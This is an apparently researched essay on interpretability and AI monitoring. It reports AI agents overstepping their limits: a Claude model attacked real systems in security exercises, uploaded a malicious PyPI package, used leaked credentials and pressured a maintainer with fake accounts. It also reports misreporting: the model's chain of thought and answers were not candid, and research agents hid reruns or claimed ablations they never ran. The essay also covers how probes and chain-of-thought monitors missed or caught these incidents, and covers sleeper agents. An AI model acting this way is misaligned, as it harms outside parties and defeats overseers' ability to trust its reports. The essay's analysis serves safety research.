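A single noisy estimate can distort the average. Suppose a sensitivity is 1 at 99 positions, but a noisy calculation gives 200 at the hundredth. The average is 2.99, about three times the typical value, and the lens will exaggerate whatever words depend on it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, gives such noisy estimates less weight. It also removes words that turn up spuriously and traces influence backwards through the network more carefully, using a method from another variant, the R-lens. It is still one table per layer, so it is as easy to use as the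 original.

A lens ranks words for any list of numbers, including one that encodes nothing a person would put into words. It also can't easily show a concept that has no one-word name, or the relation between two concepts. If "bridge" and "collapse" both score highly, the model might be predicting a collapse, ruling one out or retrieving a news story. Ayonrinde and Lindsey tested whether the J++ lens reveals intermediate steps in reasoning where researchers know what the steps should be, but people investigating real misbehaviour usually don't know this.

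### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026, those investigators had four serious incidents to work on, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of past tests, then assessed them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

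In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. The model's chain of thought described the internet as a simulation throughout.

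At the end of July, Anthropic took this reasoning largely at face value and reported that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". So the chain of thought had misled the investigators, and white-box tools ought to be most valuable when this happens.

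The investigators corrected the mistake mainly through black-box experiments. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but failed to do so while pursuing its task.

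The investigators also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. When asked about possible harm, the model admitted it 13% of the time by default and 27% when told that its answer was private, which is further evidence that its answers weren't entirely candid.

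Two white-box tools made small contributions. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in ordinary text. When Mythos 5's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the T-lens showed elevated scores for words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. More strikingly, in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the NLA description of its activations indicated that something was real.

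The 19% figure is hard to interpret. An NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the model, and copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the evidence as real when they saw it without the surrounding transcript. The verbalizer could have drawn the same conclusion from information in the activation about a web page, even if the model never did during the incident. It would help to know how often NLAs report that something is "real" when a model is working in a true simulation and has good reason to say so.

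The investigators also used NLAs to look for signs that the model was rationalising its actions. They counted a sign only if it appeared in at least three of five repeated descriptions, which rules out some chance inventions. They found such signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). But Anthropic points out that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless.

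The same method had a better control in another incident, involving an internal research model. When asked, this model often said that it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued anyway. NLAs showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. But only the first group contained arguments for continuing, so the difference could again come from the text.

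Anthropic calls the white-box evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and says it only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience with them. This is a modest result for tools meant to reveal what a model's statements leave out. The white-box evidence was consistent with the other experiments, but Anthropic would probably have reached the same main conclusions without it.

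They also did not find what caused the problem. Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning like Mythos 5's and found milder forms but no single cause. None of its pre-release tests had indicated misconduct this severe.

A separate incident occurred during tests at AISI that deliberately included internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI also says the incident caused no real-world harm. Both organisations investigated, so at least the conclusions about this case don't depend on the developer alone.

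### Probes as cheap monitors

A probe used as a monitor only has to flag quickly that something needs attention, which is simpler than explaining what a model was thinking. It adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, a simple probe needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

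Anthropic uses this advantage to protect its models against people seeking help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that need little computing power check every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system, which includes probes on the model's activations, used about one-fortieth as much computing power as an otherwise similar classifier that read every exchange in full, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

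The two-stage design makes the probe's false positives more tolerable. Suppose a probe flags 5% of conversations, including nearly all the harmful ones. Most of the flagged conversations will be harmless, and refusing them all would make the product too frustrating to use. But if the expensive classifier checks only that 5%, its cost falls by a factor of 20, and it can clear most of the innocent users. Harmful requests that the probe misses still never reach the classifier, and nobody can count them in real traffic.

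Google DeepMind has also put probes into Gemini, after finding that simple ones failed on long texts. For example, suppose a probe averages its score over all tokens. If 50 harmful tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 in a text of 500 tokens but 0.001 in one of 50,000. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues describe probes that handle long texts better, for instance by giving more weight to the most suspicious tokens. They found that probes and language-model classifiers work best together, so probes, a white-box method, have not replaced black-box classifiers.

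The incidents let Anthropic compare several of its monitors on actual misbehaviour. It had switched off its cyber safeguards for the exercises, so it ran them on the transcripts afterwards:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores on the model's actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| A classifier that judges each proposed action | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
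| A monitor that also reads the chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

The probes were the most consistent, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But they detect hacking in general, whether or not the model has permission. They flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the models were still attacking their practice targets as instructed. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in security exercises because they would stop the exercises themselves, which is also how they would have prevented the incidents.

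The monitor that read Mythos 5's chain of thought did badly because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. New monitors built to block escapes from a test environment also caught the incidents reliably. Because other monitors could recognise these attacks, the case for probes in deployed systems rests mainly on their low cost.

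### Where the tools came from

Much of this work didn't depend on the ambitious programme. Researchers were training probes on neural networks years before the circuits programme began in 2020. They can compute a steering direction from two prompts only by subtracting one set of activations from the other, and they can train an activation oracle without identifying a circuit. The black-box experiments on the incidents relied even less on attempts at reverse engineering.

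SAEs clearly came out of ambitious research, and they supplied ten of the fourteen directions in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. The origins of the newest tools are more mixed. NLAs reconstruct activations as SAEs do, but from sentences instead of a dictionary of features. The Jacobian lens starts from the residual-stream view of a transformer, which Anthropic's researchers developed while trying to reverse-engineer small models. The Decoder describes the lens as a continuation of the company's earlier interpretability work.

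Researchers working on near-term tools could probably have built their monitors without this work, but discovering what to look for would have been harder. Anthropic found the "Fake or suspicious content" feature by checking which SAE features had become more active on safety tests as training progressed, so no one had to guess in advance that this concept would matter. The feature was one of the two most effective directions in the longer tests. The other came from a prompt pair, which someone could write only after suspecting that the model's behavior depended on whether a scenario was fictional.

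The near-term tools used on Sonnet 4.5 couldn't show how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, so the researchers suggested using circuit-finding methods in future work to find out.

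## Can evidence from inside a network show that a model is safe?

It is harder to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. One good finding can reveal a dangerous goal, but a developer who has probed, steered and audited a model without finding anything wrong may still have missed one. To show that a model has no dangerous goals, researchers have to cover everything in the network that could matter, including the parts they don't understand.

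### Finding a danger and ruling one out

Suppose researchers find a mechanism that makes a model write insecure code for one particular customer, and the insecure code stops when they ablate the mechanism. If they have ruled out mistakes, they have shown that the model is dangerous, even if they understand nothing else about it. But if they find no dangerous mechanism and conclude that the model has none, they could be wrong even if they are right about everything they examined, because there could be one in a part of the network they didn't examine.

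Claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge have the same problem. A model that no longer answers questions about bioweapons may still have the knowledge. Nanda described to Wiblin a well-known case in which David Bau's research group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that it had mostly overridden the old fact without erasing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda thinks "unlearning" methods usually suppress knowledge similarly, and people with access to the weights can often undo the suppression.

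An invented example shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and a detector catches 80% of the dangerous ones and falsely flags 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 80 | 20 |
| 900 safe models | 45 | 855 |

Of the 875 models with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, so the risk has fallen from 10% to 2.3%, which is still about 1 in 44. If the detector actually catches only 30% of dangerous models, 70 of them get a clean result and the risk is 7.6%. To bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000, the detector would have to catch about 99.1% of dangerous models.

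In the first case, a flag raises the risk to 64%. Unlike a clean result, it also gives investigators a starting point, because they can run more experiments on the 125 flagged models to try to separate the 80 true positives from the 45 false positives.

### Nanda's case for several safeguards

Developers now discover jailbreaks only by trying them. Amodei hopes that better interpretability will let them block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has, which testing can't do. Others argue that interpretability is the only reliable way to catch a deceptive AI, because its internal computation would be much harder to fake than its answers.

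Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, rejects that argument, which Nanda once believed. Nanda objects that people treat the flaws of black-box tests as fatal but overlook equally serious flaws in white-box ones. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers can't measure how much because nobody has a true account of a network to compare the results with. Nanda thinks deception would probably belong to the orderly part of a model rather than its long tail of messy rules of thumb, but can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

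The hardest part is proving that a model lacks something, such as a circuit for deception. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule one out. Nanda roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects neither white-box nor black-box methods to reach it for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. This forecast has a large exception, because Nanda doesn't know what huge numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve.

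Nanda therefore wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. A probe that needs little compute can flag cases for a slower check. Steering can make behavioural tests more informative, and researchers can use internal evidence to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then confirm them by other means. A white-box method doesn't have to be more accurate than the others to be worth adding, as long as it tends to fail on different models.

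In the earlier example, adding a second detector as good as the first lowers the risk after two clean results to about 0.5% if the two make their mistakes independently. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, the risk stays at 2.3%. Developers can't assume independence just because one method uses activations and the other uses text. Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated, and a monitor that read its chain of thought accepted this. A probe for lying could also have failed in that incident if the model wasn't representing its statements as lies.

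Several people answered the essay by trying to make the task easier. One argued that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could then run only that part and leave out anything dangerous in the rest. This is clever because developers could build a safer model without having to search for the danger. But another doubted that any published explanation covers more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it describes.

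Another reply was that a part researchers think they understand can carry information that nobody has understood. Researchers may label a feature "French", but a copy of the model built from features also uses the feature's exact strength. If later layers respond differently to strengths of 3.1 and 3.2, the label doesn't explain why.

Another commenter thought developers could do without full coverage. On this view, a capable model that is already close to aligned will either help its developers make the next model better aligned or deceive them to protect its own goals. Developers would only have to find out whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which would be much easier to measure. However, this works only if models don't settle somewhere in between, and a fall in measured deception could also mean that newer models' deception is harder to detect.

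### What a search can miss

AI agents can now describe large numbers of neurons, so a developer might check a random sample. In another invented example, researchers check 3,000 neurons chosen at random from a model's 10 million. They make no mistakes and find no dangerous neurons. If 1 neuron in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of a sample this size containing none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1 neuron in 1,000 is dangerous.

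That still allows 10,000 dangerous neurons. To be 95% confident that there were none, the researchers would have to check 9.5 million. Even a few neurons can matter a great deal, as they did in the true-or-false judgements that Ahmad and colleagues studied.

Even checking every neuron individually wouldn't be enough if the danger lay in a combination of neurons. A model might sabotage code only when it detects both that a certain date has passed and that nobody will review its work. Representing either condition is useful for ordinary tasks, so an inspector would probably judge each one harmless. Ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs. At a million combinations a second, checking every pair would take about 19 months, and checking every group of three would take about five million years. Researchers could skip most of these combinations if they knew which neurons interact.

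*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to measure this. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but uses one dictionary of features for several layers. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied, on average, only 30% of a neuron's combined input from the features. When the researchers kept only that feature at each neuron in a middle layer, they retained just 10% of the performance that the full dictionary recovered. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature raised this to 63%.

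The same researchers found significant interactions between features in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger is present. These findings are preliminary, but they are a reason to doubt any safety argument based on checking features one at a time.

Sleeper agents, like the models in auditing games, have flaws that researchers planted. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. A natural flaw could develop gradually during broad training and use the same parts of the network as useful abilities. But planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones if researchers train the model to hide them.

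If a detector catches 80% of planted flaws and 30% of natural ones, a developer who uses the first figure will report a risk of 2.3% when the true risk is 7.6%. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable.

### The unexplained remainder

Researchers who check every feature in a dictionary still haven't checked the whole activation x, because the dictionary leaves a remainder, r. Even if every feature looks safe, they can't tell from the features whether r is safe.

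A small remainder can have a large effect. Suppose an activation vector x has length 10, and the remainder r, the part the dictionary doesn't capture, has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest. The dictionary then accounts for 99% of the squared length of x. But if a later neuron responds only to the direction of r, the remainder supplies its entire input. Anthropic's attribution graphs represent the remainder as error nodes.

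Dictionary training normally reduces the average remainder on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead studied the worst case among inputs close to a given sentence, for both SAEs and transcoders. They searched for bad cases to get a lower bound on the worst-case remainder, then used a formal verifier to prove an upper bound for the whole region. In GPT-2, the worst-case remainder was substantial at every layer and grew in later layers. Both bounds rose, so the growth isn't only due to a loose upper bound.

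Ladner and Althoff also tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In their main example, an auditor who sees features for growing a pathogen would refuse the request. After a slight change in wording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture instead. Replacing one word with a synonym could leave only eight or nine of the top 20 SAE features unchanged in the worst-affected layer of GPT-2. In Gemma 2 2B, about 15 stayed the same. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two unchanged in GPT-2.

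Some of this instability comes from the model itself. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful dictionary should reflect such changes. But whatever its cause, the instability is a problem for an auditor who blocks requests because of a few named features.

Training can reduce the remainder considerably. When Ladner and Althoff trained a GPT-2 SAE for the worst case, the proven upper limit on its error fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. Their verifier also can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so they had to define the region separately at each layer.

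### Proving how a network behaves

A proof about a whole network would cover the remainder and the combinations. The simplest way to write one is to run the network on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a network lets researchers write a shorter proof.

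They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63, about 16.8 million possible inputs, and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. The input 12, 40, 7, 31 produces 40 because nearly all the attention goes to the 40.

Gross and colleagues used this structure to avoid most of the checking. They showed that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. They could shorten the proof further with their explanation of how attention depends on a number's size.

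| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but combine the parts more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy is 99.9% in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because the explanation is slightly wrong, and a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

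The proofs in the last two rows differ in how much they use the relationships between the model's parts. Suppose part A adds either 0 or 10 to the score for the right answer, and part B always adds the other amount, so the total is always 10. If we consider the parts separately, each is guaranteed to add only 0, and we can prove only that the total is at least 0. If we also use the relationship between A and B, we can prove that the total is 10 with hardly any extra work. Better understanding gives a tighter bound here, and in other cases a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the simplified account of attention matched the model more closely.

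The accuracy a proof can guarantee is a stricter test of an explanation than ablation, because the proof has to allow for whatever values the unexplained parts could take, including those that would reduce accuracy most.

The same strictness makes proofs hard to scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to turn a crosscoder into a proof without designing each proof by hand. The largest possible error at each layer is the previous layer's largest possible error, multiplied by the most that the layer could magnify it, plus any new error the layer adds. If each layer could double an error and adds 1, the limit after ten layers is 1,023, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. With current crosscoders, the resulting guarantee is meaningful for a single layer of neurons but not for a whole model.

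Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. If they are right, better dictionaries alone won't solve the problem.

Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that each circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. This is a much stronger guarantee than agreement on a few test images, but a region around known images is far from covering every input a deployed model might receive.

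Safety claims are also harder to define, and nobody has a definition of "never deceives its user" as exact as the one for "outputs the largest number". An average can also hide the cases that matter, since a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 mistakes among the 16.8 million inputs.

### Estimating instead of proving

ARC also reasons from a network's structure but doesn't require proof. It makes a best estimate about whatever it hasn't explained, instead of assuming the worst, and revises that estimate when someone finds more structure.

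ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the advantage with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions are met at once. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and researchers know from the network's structure that the three are independent, so the chance of all three is 1 in 10¹⁸. Measuring that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

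The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have had to allow for this, but an estimate can miss it. The explanation therefore has to capture the connections that matter, whether or not people can read it.

Rare events matter because they can become common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then could easily miss the problem.

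ARC conjectures that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, if it has a good enough explanation. The explanation should be about as long as the network's weights or shorter. A more practical version adds that finding the explanation should take no more computation than training the network did. ARC would consider it well worth roughly doubling the computation used for training to avoid a catastrophe.

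In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a simple kind of network over random inputs without running the network on any of them. The network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists only of layers of neurons, and its weights were random.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it receives 0.6 times one input plus 0.8 times another, where the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the sum is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the sum follows the same bell curve. The neuron sets negative values to zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If the network multiplies the neuron's output by 5, the network's average output is about 2.

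In deeper layers, the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, and neurons that share inputs vary together. Wu and colleagues track this with quantities called cumulants. They start with the averages, then add how much pairs of neurons vary together, and then how much larger groups do. Each addition takes more computation and, in a wide enough network, makes the estimate more accurate.

In networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues' best methods had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, the error was roughly 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a related class of networks with fixed depth, their best method eventually outperforms sampling as the layers get wider.

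The new method's advantage over sampling was especially large for rare events. When there is only enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a typical error below 30%. A developer worried about rare catastrophes would want to estimate such small probabilities.

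A random network has learned nothing, so it has no dangerous goal to find. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says it plans to explain trained networks by starting with an explanation of a random network and adjusting it after each step of training. The first stage isn't finished, because ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC therefore opened the problem to outside contestants. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used random networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide.

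Language models add other problems. Wu and colleagues could describe their inputs with a formula, but developers have only examples of the text their users write. Someone also has to decide which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC suggests that other AI systems could judge this, but a model smarter than its judges might fool them. Even a perfect estimate would then leave out the catastrophic outputs that the judges missed.

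Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, describes the programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that whatever a computation reliably does has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behaviour by training, and he gives this less than even odds.

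Success would let researchers explain why a model is accurate in training and predict when that will change. They might find, for example, that it answers truthfully only when it detects signs that it is being trained. In August 2026, Christiano put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes a similar estimate, made on a November podcast, of a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding "in a game-changing way".

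### What a safety case could cite now

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. No developer can yet include in one a useful formal limit on how often a large language model will deceive people, but evidence from inside the network can support narrower claims.

The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, support the claim that the model's good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising tests. A developer citing them should also report the random-feature controls and acknowledge that the model may still have recognised some tests during steering. The number of scenarios also matters because, even without steering, finding no misbehaviour in 100 independent scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3% in scenarios of the same kind.

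Developers can cite probes as part of a monitoring system if they state how many attacks of each kind the probes catch, how often the probes raise false alarms and what happens after a probe flags something. They can cite an audit that found nothing if they describe how thorough it was and how often the same auditors found flaws in other models. They should give the remaining risk as a range that allows for natural flaws being harder to find. In the invented example, reporting "between 2% and 8%" would be more honest than reporting "2.3%".

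Some safety cases don't have to rule out bad goals. A developer might argue that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it had bad goals, because it has limited permissions and other systems check its work. Internal monitors then only have to increase the chance of catching misconduct, which the developer can test by having people or other models attack the safeguards.

Evidence of a problem inside a network deserves much more weight than a failure to find any, and could justify delaying a release. One person who replied to Nanda doubted that internal evidence alone would persuade others that a model was deceptive. Investigators would have a stronger case if they used the evidence to predict when the model would misbehave, and then showed that it did.

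## Could full understanding arrive in time to matter?

A guarantee about a model is most useful if developers have it before they release the model. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

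### The 2027 goal

This goal requires much less than full understanding. Amodei compares Anthropic's intended tool to an MRI scanner, which doctors can use without a complete theory of the body. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for flaws that jailbreaks could exploit, retrain the model to remove what they found, and scan it again.

Amodei expected a mature scanner to take longer than the goal suggests. He bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. If powerful AI arrives in 2026 or 2027, the scanner will come three to nine years too late. Amodei proposed putting more researchers on the problem. He also proposed restricting chip exports to China, so that democracies with a one- or two-year lead could spend part of it on interpretability. On his timeline, even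 a two-year lead wouldn't be enough unless the research also sped up.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic hasn't met the goal, though "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal any conduct as serious as Mythos 5's attacks on real computers, and its white-box tools added little to the investigation afterwards. Nobody can measure the shortfall exactly, because "most problems" is a share of an unknown total. Lindsey's team now chooses much of its work to pay off immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Eighteen months from now is mid-2028, so some of that work would come too late for the goal even if everything went well.

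Much work remained when Amodei wrote the essay. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Amodei also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and people had found only a small number by hand.

### How an AI agent studies a network

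AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that people had already explained.

The agent receives 20 example prompts and one component, such as an attention head from the circuit for the name task in GPT-2. It starts with data on which tokens the head attends to and which words the model favours at that stage. It then writes down three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to tell them apart. If the head seems to pick out who receives a gift, the agent might replace "gave a drink to" with "talked to" and see whether the head behaves the same way. It can also copy in the head's activation from a different prompt and measure how the model's answer changes. The agent repeats this cycle until it settles on a description, which took an average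 of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component.

A second model, GPT-5, judged whether each description matched the published one. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a single request to Claude that included a fixed set of results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) found a clearer benefit for a different task, describing single features and neurons. Its agents tested competing hypotheses and improved on one-shot labels in Gemma 2 models and weight-sparse transformers.

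Published explanations are a poor standard for grading an agent's answers, partly because the agent may have read them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any data, it listed particular heads and their roles. They then mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy held up until about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply, so it was using the results, though it may also have relied on memory.

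The answer key can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one attention head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. In 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time, so an agent that described it correctly could have lost marks.

Researchers can avoid both problems by using networks whose workings they know in advance, as Khan, Kohli and colleagues did in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). They used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, with 163 components in all. The best agent put 79% of the components into the right one of five categories. Always choosing the commonest category would have scored 44%. Khan and colleagues then tried three of the agents on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B,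 an ordinary language model:

| Model behind the agent | Small networks whose task it identified | Attempts at running code that worked | Llama components it described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |

Gemini did best at identifying the small networks' tasks and worst on the real model, where it often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activity matched the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the agents, but Gemini's drop from best to worst is a reason not to trust scores from small networks alone. Developers have released stronger models since, so current agents may make fewer mistakes.

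Khan and colleagues also gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the small networks without a prescribed procedure. It ran a causal experiment on only 15 of them, relied on observation for 12, and guessed the task from examples for the other 4 without loading the network. Yet it identified 77% of the tasks, the same share as an agent that had to test its hypotheses, so grading only the answers would not have revealed the missing experiments.

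Other groups are building larger systems. *Mechanist* (2026) describes one in which separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, verify the results and plan the next round. Goodfire's agents have already described large numbers of neurons.

Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), an Oxford research agenda, proposes that agents also repair the model. In its main example, a doctor doubts a diagnosis and asks the system to justify it. An agent finds the features responsible and explains them in medical terms. If the doctor replies that an assumption doesn't fit this patient, the agent compares several ways of editing the model, predicts their side effects and makes the best edit permanent.

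Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, which is a good test because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer fails it. But the plan relies heavily on the expert being right. In another of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight. The agenda treats jet lag as a more likely cause than a lung infection and suggests steering the model's future answers accordingly. This correction could be dangerous, because breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. So far, the system is only a proposal.

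### Could agents do the whole job?

Explaining a given component is a narrow task. Full understanding probably also requires new ideas, such as better units than neurons or SAE features, and agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye report that the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help.

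Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. An interpretability agent could likewise repeat an ablation with different prompts until the result supported its hypothesis.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two more cases. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results. But Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

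AI already helps a lot when progress can be measured with a number. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

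If all interpretability research had sped up that much from April 2025, Amodei's five to ten years would shrink to about three to five and a half, which still runs past 2027. This estimate is rough because the pilot covered a single engineering task. The task also shows why acceleration alone might not help, since a faster training script is useful to people building more powerful models as well as to people studying them. Interpretability can catch up only if agents speed it up more than they speed up work on capabilities.

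Parts of the ambitious programme do have good metrics. An agent can measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, how much error a decomposition adds, or whether a new method beats sampling on ARC's estimation problem. Agents should help most with this kind of work. Someone still has to decide whether a high score amounts to understanding, which is closer to the open-ended research that agents have struggled with.

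### Who checks what the agents write?

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and agents can test many claims by changing the model. But Tan thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to trusting the results. Agents sometimes claimed to have run ablations that weren't in their code.

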